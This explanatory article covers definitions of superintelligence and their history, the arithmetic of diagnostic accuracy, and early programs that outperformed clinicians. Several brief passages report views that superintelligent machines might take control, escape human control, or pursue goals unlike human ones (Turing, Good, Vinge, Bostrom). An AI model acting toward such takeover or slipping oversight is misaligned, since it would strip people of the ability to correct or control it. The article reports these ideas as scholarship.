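# Superintelligence: what the word means, whether it is plausible, and what it would change in medicine and ethics

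## What it means to call a machine superintelligent

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually an artificial one, that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. It now also appears in medical journals, where reviews of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to present it as the last of three stages, after the narrow tools that hospitals already use and a general AI that matches human ability.

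Abbas, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Smart Healthcare*, give one of the boldest definitions of superintelligence. They describe a system that would far surpass the most capable people in every field, including ethics and emotional intelligence as well as medicine and scientific discovery. It would design new drugs and clinical trials on its own and decide hard bioethical cases precisely and fairly, though they call all of this hypothetical.

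Other reviews describe superintelligence differently. In *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, Ueda, Walston and colleagues (2025) describe an AI that would surpass human intelligence across "virtually all fields of endeavor". In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues (2026) refer to exceeding people in speed, quality and decision-making, without naming any fields. Some of this language comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Will artificial intelligence solve the human resource crisis in healthcare?* credited it to him in 2018. *An Introduction to AI for Clinicians*, a tutorial from March 2026, notes that people still dispute the exact definition of superintelligence and whether it is possible.

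### Four parts of the claim

A sentence like the one from Abbas and colleagues makes several claims at once. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) began characterising superintelligence by asking which tasks the system has to do better, and better than which humans. The system's accuracy and speed also matter. Definitions differ considerably on these four points, and some do not address all of them.

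| Definition | Which fields | Compared with whom | How good | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | every domain | the most capable human minds | far beyond them | not stated |
| Ueda and colleagues | virtually all | human intelligence | beyond it | not stated |
| Merlo and colleagues | not stated | human capabilities | better in quality and decisions | faster |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all | large groups of experts | beyond them | about ten times faster |

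Broad superiority over humans is hard to establish because even medicine alone covers many kinds of work. A system can read mammograms better than every radiologist and still be useless at explaining the result to the patient. Its success on one task is evidence about its ability on other tasks only to the extent that they are similar.

The comparator (the people or method a system has to beat, and the tools they may use) varies just as much. Beating a typical adult is very different from beating a good specialist or a hospital's whole cancer team, and it also matters a lot whether a doctor has a search engine. Genewein and colleagues point out that the human standard also rises as better technology makes people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

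A machine can be faster than people without being more accurate. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has been using Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Goertzel finds Astra faster than he is, but unable to do anything he could not do on his own. For Goertzel's purposes, then, Astra is superhuman in speed but not in quality. The speed is still useful, but this is a weaker claim than the one in the medical reviews.

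### Narrow systems, general systems and language models

A narrow superhuman system beats people at only one task or in one field. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give two examples from board games: Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi better than any human. They also consider an AI adviser that would surpass people at moral reasoning but need not be good at anything else. So the "ethics" part of the opening claim could in principle be true of a machine even if the rest were false.

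Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. It usually ranks below superintelligence, though the boundary is not sharp. Genewein and colleagues observe that current models already outperform people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A system can therefore be superhuman but narrow, as a pocket calculator is, or general despite being barely articulate, as the first large language models were.

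A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and produces new text in the same way. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, a medical article from March 2026, describes such models as able to handle a wide range of tasks with little or no further training. This versatility is why people who expect AGI usually expect it from language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI has already arrived. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because predicting words well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than people do and would learn much better from it.

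The abilities of language models are also uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their profile across ten cognitive domains as "jagged" because they are strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poor in long-term memory storage.

As of December 2026, the best AI systems outperform experts at many tasks, including solving some long-open mathematical problems, but no system yet does so in every field. In September, OpenAI suggested that, with Astra, AGI might have arrived or be imminent. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

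The word has also acquired a looser use. In autumn 2026, an executive order from President Trump told US agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in most official materials. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*, Musk said that his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, and Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also adopted the term. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treats the change as public relations. In this sense, "SI" means any AI, including narrow AI, so its use in a press release does not imply that a system surpasses the best human minds.

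### Accuracy in medicine

Measuring the accuracy of a medical test takes at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test identifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy. The same two numbers can describe the accuracy of an AI or a doctor reading scans.

A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. This probability is the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the probability that a person with a negative result does not have it. The statistical primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as broadly stable properties of a test, whereas both predictive values change with prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

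The effect is much larger than most people expect. Linn, Tzafrir and Gueron (2020), in *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing*, work through a case in which an airport screens 1,000 travellers. One per cent of them, 10 people, have COVID-19, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 9 of the 10 infected travellers and misses one. Of the 990 healthy travellers it clears 891 and wrongly flags 99. That makes 108 positive results, of which 9 are right, so the positive predictive value is 9/108, or 8.3%. A negative result, on the other hand, is right 99.9% of the time. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

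positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With these numbers it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), which is again 8.3%.

Most positive results are false because there are 99 healthy travellers for every infected one. Even a 10% rate of false alarms among the healthy produces eleven false positives for every true one. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a test that caught all ten infected travellers would still be right in only 9% of its positive results. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% instead would lift that share to about 48%. Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor guide to this problem. It is 90% in the example, and a test that declared every traveller healthy would score 99% without detecting a single infection.

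This matters for any study that compares an AI with doctors, because researchers choose the mix of cases. Linn and colleagues describe a study with 100 ill and 100 healthy participants, an artificial prevalence of 50%. At that prevalence, the same test has a positive predictive value of 90%. An AI with an excellent score on a balanced set of cases may therefore produce mostly false alarms when a hospital uses it on every patient.

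Doctors themselves often get this reasoning wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians from two hospitals and 56 psychology and medical students. Between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly, depending on the problem, and 93% of the physicians got the problem about a coronavirus PCR test wrong. The physicians as a group did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence, though specialists and senior physicians scored significantly better than junior ones.

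The sample is small, and the problems gave their numbers as percentages, which people find harder than plain counts like those in the airport example. Even so, a pocket calculator programmed with the formula would beat most of the physicians, which is a very narrow kind of superhuman performance. Because junior and senior physicians scored differently, an AI's margin over physicians can also depend a lot on which ones the researchers recruit.

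### Accuracy in ethics

All of these figures depend on someone being able to find out who was really ill. Doctors usually learn this from a biopsy, a better test or the later course of the disease. There is no agreed way to check the answer to a moral question, such as whether a doctor should have told a frightened patient a comforting lie. Anyone who claims that a machine judges such cases more accurately than people do must therefore first argue for some account of what "accurately" means.

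Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two problems that researchers tend to treat as one when they test AI on ethics. The moral value problem is to give answers that match the values people hold. Formally, the system has to predict how a given population's judgements will be distributed, for instance what share would condemn the doctor's lie. The moral norm problem is to start from an ethical theory, identify the morally relevant features of the case and derive a verdict by valid steps. Neither ability implies the other, because a system might predict public opinion perfectly without ever producing a valid argument, and a system that reasons flawlessly from a theory will disagree with the public wherever the public rejects what the theory implies.

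Agreement with people is the easier of the two to measure, since psychologists already have questionnaires for it. But it cannot show that a machine is better than people, because a perfect score only means that the machine gives the same answers they do. A machine with better moral judgement than the public would lose marks wherever its judgement was better, just as an abolitionist would have failed a test on slavery scored against the majority view of a slave-owning society.

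Ethical theories avoid that problem, but they conflict with one another. Kierans and colleagues use harm as an example. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, adds up the harms to everyone affected. A Kantian will not use a person merely as a means, whatever the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. All three care about harm, yet they can reach different verdicts on the same lie. A system could apply each theory correctly and still leave open which verdict the doctor should follow. Even within one theory, Kierans and colleagues find no shared data on how to apply it correctly. Each group of researchers writes its own, so a model may do well on one version of utilitarianism and badly on another, with no clear basis for comparing the two scores.

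Some researchers grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 human-written criteria for judging how a model works towards its answer. This seems a sensible approach when there is no answer key, but Kierans and colleagues object that a low mark does not show whether the model misunderstood a principle or misapplied it, and that the scoring favours short answers that meet the criteria without showing much reasoning.

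We can still check for some moral mistakes. Under nearly any moral theory, an adviser is wrong to misstate the medical facts or to treat two identical cases differently for no reason, and a machine could well make fewer of both mistakes than people do. That would not settle whether the machine would be right more often about what to do, or whether anyone should accept its advice on trust.

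## 1950 to 2014: how superintelligence was defined

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known early test of machine intelligence, in which a computer could count as thinking if it answered typed questions as a human would. A machine needed only to match people and got no credit for surpassing them. One that did long sums instantly would reveal that it was not human. Turing advised builders to program a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to program an adult's.

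Turing went further a year later in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he expected them to take control at some stage. He did not specify how far they would surpass humans, or in which fields.

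### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good had worked in Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) pointed out that people could use a capable enough machine to design a better one. He wrote that this would lead to an "explosion" in which machines took over every problem in science and technology, and that it might end in a utopia or in human extermination.

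Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he reasoned, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the cost, and one with the baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. He expected science to then advance far faster than ever before, with medicine making "giant strides every month" until the elimination of disease caused overpopulation. He guessed the date would be 1978. He admitted that machines might hit a ceiling and be able only to retrieve information, translate languages and write uninspired poetry, but he thought this unlikely.

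Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

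The argument skips a step, because the definition makes the machine a better designer than any person but does not guarantee that it can design something better than itself. If people designed the first machine unaided, then the machine, as a far better designer, ought to be able to improve on their work, unless it is already close to the best machine possible. Even if it can, the definition does not specify how much each generation would improve on the last, and researchers still dispute whether the gains would grow or shrink.

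Good's requirement that the machine surpass people at all intellectual activities is also stronger than the explosion needs, since skill at designing machines would be enough to start it. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes this process beginning with a system that is below human level in most respects but is good at programming and AI research. Such a system would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and might be unable to diagnose a rash, but it could still produce a successor that was ultraintelligent.

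### Vinge's forecast

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. By 2023, thirty years later, no machine surpassed people in every field, though 2030 has not yet passed.

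Vinge quoted Good's definition with approval but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also saw routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI, including biological improvement of the human brain and computer interfaces so intimate that the user would count as superhuman.

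Vinge's most useful contribution to the definition was to distinguish two ways of being superhuman. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind equivalent to a human one that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a deeper difference, which Vinge found hard to describe, so he used the example of a dog. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would arrive at a single human insight. If he was right, a machine could think a million times faster than a doctor and still never have an idea that the doctor was incapable of having.

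### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Most of the paper is about timing. He estimated the brain's processing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, extrapolated the growth of computer speeds, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

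Bostrom's shorter 2014 definition required a superintelligence to outperform humans by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". It replaced "the best human brains" with "humans", which looks like a much lower standard. He probably didn't intend to lower it, because thirty pages later he compares superintelligences with "the best current human minds". But that version requires them to outperform those minds only across "many very general cognitive domains", which is weaker than virtually all domains. "Bostrom's definition" could therefore refer to any of three slightly different definitions.

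Bostrom also dropped general wisdom and social skills from the wording. "Virtually all domains" presumably still covers most social skills, but he now treated wisdom separately, as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagined an organisation that could run almost any business and invent almost any technology, yet neglected some danger that eventually destroyed it. If capable enough, it would still be superintelligent. He warned against including every admirable trait in a single concept of intelligence.

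This is the most important change for ethics. The 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to be wiser than the wisest person, so it would be odd to ask whether its advice on a hard case was any good. The 2014 definition leaves that question open, and anyone who thinks a superintelligence would give good moral advice has to argue for it.

Bostrom also changed how he treated groups. In 1998 he excluded companies and the scientific community because, he argued, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In 2014 he allowed a group to qualify if it vastly outperformed every existing system across many general domains. No present organisation comes close, and he thought even a 50% rise in the world's population would not be nearly enough.

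Both definitions leave the hardware open. The 1998 paper says it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Both also leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, which could matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it but has no bearing on whether it outperforms them. Neither definition specifies its goals. Bostrom argued in 2014 that an AI's goals could differ radically from human ones, and that there was no reason to expect it to feel love or pride unless someone deliberately built them in. On this view, a superintelligence could know better than any oncologist how to keep a patient alive and still have no inclination to do it.

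Chess programs fail both definitions because chess is only one field. Experts in the 1950s thought that a machine able to play chess well would have reached the core of human intellect, since good play seemed to need abstract concepts, strategy and flexible planning. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough, and a program built this way could do nothing else. Bostrom therefore counts the chess program Deep Fritz as smart only within its domain. He allows the phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" as long as the speaker names the domain, such as an "engineering superintelligence". By the same convention, a program that read scans far better than any radiologist would be a radiological superintelligence, and calling it simply a superintelligence would be misleading.

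### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom then distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take. One of them, a speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular person's brain, running on fast hardware. Suppose the person was an emergency physician and the emulation runs 10,000 times faster than she did. During a cardiac arrest, when chest compressions come about half a second apart, it would have the equivalent of about 83 minutes between compressions to reread the patient's record and reconsider the diagnosis. It would also have all her blind spots, but far more time to notice them.

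This is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. It fits poorly with a definition based on exceeding human performance, since the emulation's final answer may be no better than the one the physician would have reached with unlimited time. The emulation counts as superintelligent only because Bostrom is interested in what a system can achieve within a reasonable time.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance is far beyond that of any existing system. It does best on problems that divide into parts which different members can solve and check separately. Reading ten million chest X-rays is such a problem, because no reading depends on any other. Much of the work of tracing a new epidemic can also be divided this way. Diagnosing a single patient with a puzzling illness is harder to divide. A million doctors could each propose a diagnosis, but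 someone would still have to fit the findings together.

To show how large such a collective would have to be, Bostrom imagines a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there. *Superintelligence* assumes that they would produce ideas rapidly, which is open to doubt. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had grown by roughly the same factor, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. These are rough counts from a comment thread, but on either explanation a million times as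 many researchers would produce far fewer than a million times as many discoveries.

The post also questions whether the collective form belongs on the list. Speed and quality are ways of being better at something, whereas adding minds is a means of becoming faster or better. A single fast mind could do nearly anything a comparable group could, without spending time on communication.

Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", by a margin at least as large as the one between people and chimpanzees or dolphins. He points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes although their minds work normally in most other ways. Their condition suggests that some abilities depend on specialised brain circuits, and there may be useful circuits that no human has.

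Prescribing is one example of what a quality superintelligence might do. A patient who takes twelve medicines has 66 pairs of drugs that might interact, and 4,083 possible combinations of two or more. Human working memory holds about four or five items, so a doctor has to check the pairs most likely to interact one by one and hope that the rest are harmless. People recognise a face without effort because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. A quality superintelligence with similar machinery for physiology might understand the joint effect of all twelve drugs on a failing kidney just as easily. Giving the doctor more time or more colleagues would not obviously produce the same understanding.

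Bostrom regards quality superintelligence as the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice. He adds that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

### The arithmetic of a million-fold speed-up

Bostrom writes that an emulation running a million times faster than a brain could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours multiplied by a million is 8,000,000 hours, or about 913 years of continuous thought. A person who worked 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to put in the same time.

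The factor of a million comes from comparing components. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a later web essay, starts from similar figures and assumes it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neuron, which would still leave an advantage of about 10,000. Neither ratio measures how fast a machine would think, because the brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at the same time, and a computer with faster parts but too few of them could be slower overall. Bostrom claims that a million-fold speed-up is physically possible, but he does not suggest that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

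He also notes that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut after centuries of continuous work, and that its memory could fill up, so it would have to forget something for each new thing it learned.

The sum assumes, too, that the work needs nothing from outside. To a faster mind, everything else slows down by the same factor:

| Speed-up | Thinking time in an eight-hour day | A patient's five-second answer seems to take | A 24-hour blood culture seems to take |
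|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 hours | 5 seconds | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 9 years | 14 hours | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 913 years | 58 days | 2,738 years |

(Bostrom's own illustration is a teacup that falls to the carpet over several hours, as seen by a mind running 10,000 times faster than normal. From a height of one metre it would be more like an hour and a quarter.)

A mathematician could use nearly all of the 913 years, but a doctor who needed to know which bacterium was in a patient's blood would spend them waiting for a culture that was only a third finished when the day ended. Bostrom accepts that physical events would seem very slow to such a mind, and expects it to prefer digital work or to handle matter with tiny tools, which can move faster than large ones. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach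 the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours at a million-fold speed-up.

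## 1954 to 2022: programs that beat doctors at single tasks

By 1965, when Good described his ultraintelligent machine, simple formulas had been outperforming psychiatrists at certain predictions for more than twenty years. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts about a person and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a clerk enters those facts into a formula or looks up the answer in a table of past cases.

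Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe an early example from 1941, in which a scoring scale predicted the results of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia better than psychiatrists did. Wittman scored each patient on 30 items from their history and psychiatric examination, with weights she chose by judgement. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts before treatment began. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatrists were right for 52% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right for about 81% and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that even the psychiatrists' score was inflated, because their forecasts probably influenced the staff who later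 judged the outcomes.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better, and the exception later turned out to rest on a statistical error. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's warning that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

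Later studies covered many more subjects, including medical diagnosis, and also favoured formulas overall. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Sixty-four studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the clinician. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which clinicians were reliably more accurate, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

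### Why the formulas won

Programs can beat doctors partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians who had used a personality questionnaire to tell psychosis from neurosis. Every equation diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. Each was based only on that clinician's judgements, including any consistent errors, but it applied the same weights every time.

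Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's rules of comparison made the result almost inevitable. The possible outcomes are few, both sides work from the same recorded data, and the better average score wins. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them have appendicitis. The most accurate rule is to diagnose appendicitis in all 100, which is right 70 times. A doctor who diagnoses it in 70 patients, but can't tell who has it, will be right about 58 times, on 49 patients with appendicitis and 9 without. She can beat the rule only if she knows something that the records leave out. The argument also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones, because the rule has to come from past cases.

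Doctors often know something that a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Any acquaintance would know to ignore the 90% figure. Meehl accepted that such cases exist but insisted on counting how often people who override a formula are right. Grove and Meehl think clinicians spot some real exceptions but lose the benefit by overriding the formula in many other cases for no good reason. They knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could learn to override it only in the clear cases.

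Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. His evidence therefore supports the superiority of formulas only on narrowly defined questions. Someone has to choose the question, list the possible answers and record the relevant facts before anyone can use the formula.

### Bayes' rule and abdominal pain

Diagnosis fits this format when only a few diseases are likely. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) reported a program that matched an experienced specialist. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built the best-known successor. They chose acute abdominal pain because it was common, hard to diagnose and nearly always due to one of seven conditions. Surgeons could also usually learn the correct diagnosis by operating.

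De Dombal's program used Bayes' theorem, the same rule that gives the predictive value of a single test, but applied it to many symptoms and several diseases at once. For each disease it calculated a product:

share of patients who have the disease × share of those who have symptom 1 × share of those who have symptom 2 × …

It then scaled the products to add up to 100% and ranked the diseases. In Leeds, about 28% of the patients had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no serious cause. If, to use invented figures, a certain tenderness occurred in 70% of appendicitis cases and 15% of non-specific ones, the products would be 0.196 and 0.074. Appendicitis would go from less likely than non-specific pain to about 2.7 times as likely. A second sign, present in 60% of appendicitis cases and 20% of non-specific ones, would triple that ratio to 8 to 1.

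Multiplying like this assumes that, among patients with the same disease, having one symptom does not make another more likely. That is often false. For example, fever and a raised white-cell count tend to occur together, so the program may in effect count the same evidence twice and give a diagnosis too high a probability.

The program still outperformed senior clinicians when de Dombal's group tested it on 304 patients during 1971. It used the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, had recorded on first seeing each patient. The program got 91.8% of the diagnoses right. The most senior clinician to see each patient got 79.6% right, often after examining the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and mistook 6 cases of non-specific pain for it, while the senior clinicians recognised 75 and made that mistake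 27 times. Eight patients had conditions that the program could not diagnose because they were not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and de Dombal's group counted all eight as errors. Wardle and Wardle (1978), in *Computer Aided Diagnosis*, put the typical improvement from such programs at about 10%.

As the trial continued, the surgeons improved. The share of appendices that burst before an operation fell from 36% to 4%, then rose again after the trial closed in August 1972. The surgeons had apparently benefited from taking part, perhaps because they had to examine every patient in the same thorough way.

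*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of a diagnostic program in eight British hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the hospitals had the program and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. The trial mostly compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes in the hospitals could account for some of the improvement.

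In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues gave some doctors only the structured form for recording symptoms, with no computer. Those doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%, so the form alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

The program's own accuracy was 68.2%, down from 91.8% in 1971. The 68.2% excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious to the doctor, but including them raised it only to a little over 70%. Adams and colleagues point out that registrars had supplied the findings in the original study, whereas these hospitals relied on more junior doctors. The program's arithmetic was no worse than before, but it could not detect a rigid abdomen that an inexperienced doctor had missed.

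### MYCIN

The Leeds program needed records of thousands of past patients. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise on serious infections, relied on specialists' knowledge written as several hundred if-then rules. One rule was roughly this: if the bacterium is gram-positive (a result of a standard stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from the decision it had to make. It looked for rules that could settle that decision, then for rules that could establish their conditions, and asked the user when it ran out of rules. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, it combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. These strengths were experts' estimates, not measured frequencies. MYCIN could also show a doctor which rules had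 led to its advice, which is harder to do when a program multiplies twenty probabilities.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN chose drugs for each case, as did five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty and three less senior doctors or students, all working from the same written summaries. The humans could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one set came from a computer.

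| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten patients. The result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The raters also disagreed with one another, so MYCIN's 65% score doesn't mean it was wrong a third of the time. In one case, four raters would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four considered that unacceptable. A more objective test was whether the drugs would have worked against the microbe that doctors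 eventually identified. MYCIN had no failures on this test, and neither did three of the five specialists.

MYCIN never entered routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. It was unclear whom a court would blame if a patient died after a doctor followed or ignored its advice. De Dombal's group had avoided some of this difficulty by comparing their computer to a stethoscope and leaving every decision to the clinician. That protects the doctor's authority, but it adds consulting the machine to the doctor's usual work.

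Consulting MYCIN was slow. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, begins with instructions on which keys delete a character, a word or a line. The user then had to type answers to a long series of questions, although most of the information was already in the patient's paper notes. In the 1979 test, someone else had already summarized each case, but a doctor on a ward would have had to do that too. The program could also help with only a few kinds of infection. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, which describes a program for the whole of internal medicine, notes that nobody had successfully adapted a program built for one limited field to more general use.

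Some observers blamed the doctors. *Medical applications of computers* (1984) said that the technical problems could all be solved, and that doctors more often had psychological difficulty adapting to new routines. Grove and Meehl suggested that clinicians feared for their jobs and their self-image and disliked the idea of a computer matching a human mind, but they thought poor scientific education mattered most. A survey taken after the 1986 trial of the Leeds program gives a somewhat different picture. Of the 76 doctors who answered, only four objected to the program on principle, while 30% complained that it took too long when they were busy. About 94% wanted hospitals to make it more widely available. They had used the program, so they probably liked it more than the average doctor did, but pride does not seem to have been their main objection.

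### Retinal photographs

Meanwhile, newspapers regularly reported that computers outperformed doctors. *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) traces such coverage back to 1984, when a lung specialist told the Wall Street Journal that his own diagnostic program was more consistent than he was. In 1991 the same newspaper reported that a computer "brain" had beaten doctors at diagnosing heart attacks in 331 emergency patients. The researchers who ran the study had claimed only that the program might be a valuable aid.

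That program was a neural network, which learns from labelled examples instead of following rules written by people. By the 2010s, much larger networks could learn directly from images, so doctors no longer had to type in findings. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a system that detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They trained it on about 128,000 photographs graded by eye doctors. *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Public Health* (Benke and Benke, 2018) gives its sensitivity as 87% and its specificity as 98%, and describes this as better than human specialists.

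The correct answer for each photograph was the majority vote of a panel of eye doctors. A system could score better than a typical panel member by agreeing with that vote more often, but the test could not show that the panel was wrong. The figures covered only photographs that were clear enough to grade. Benke and Benke noted that researchers still had to study how the system performed in clinics.

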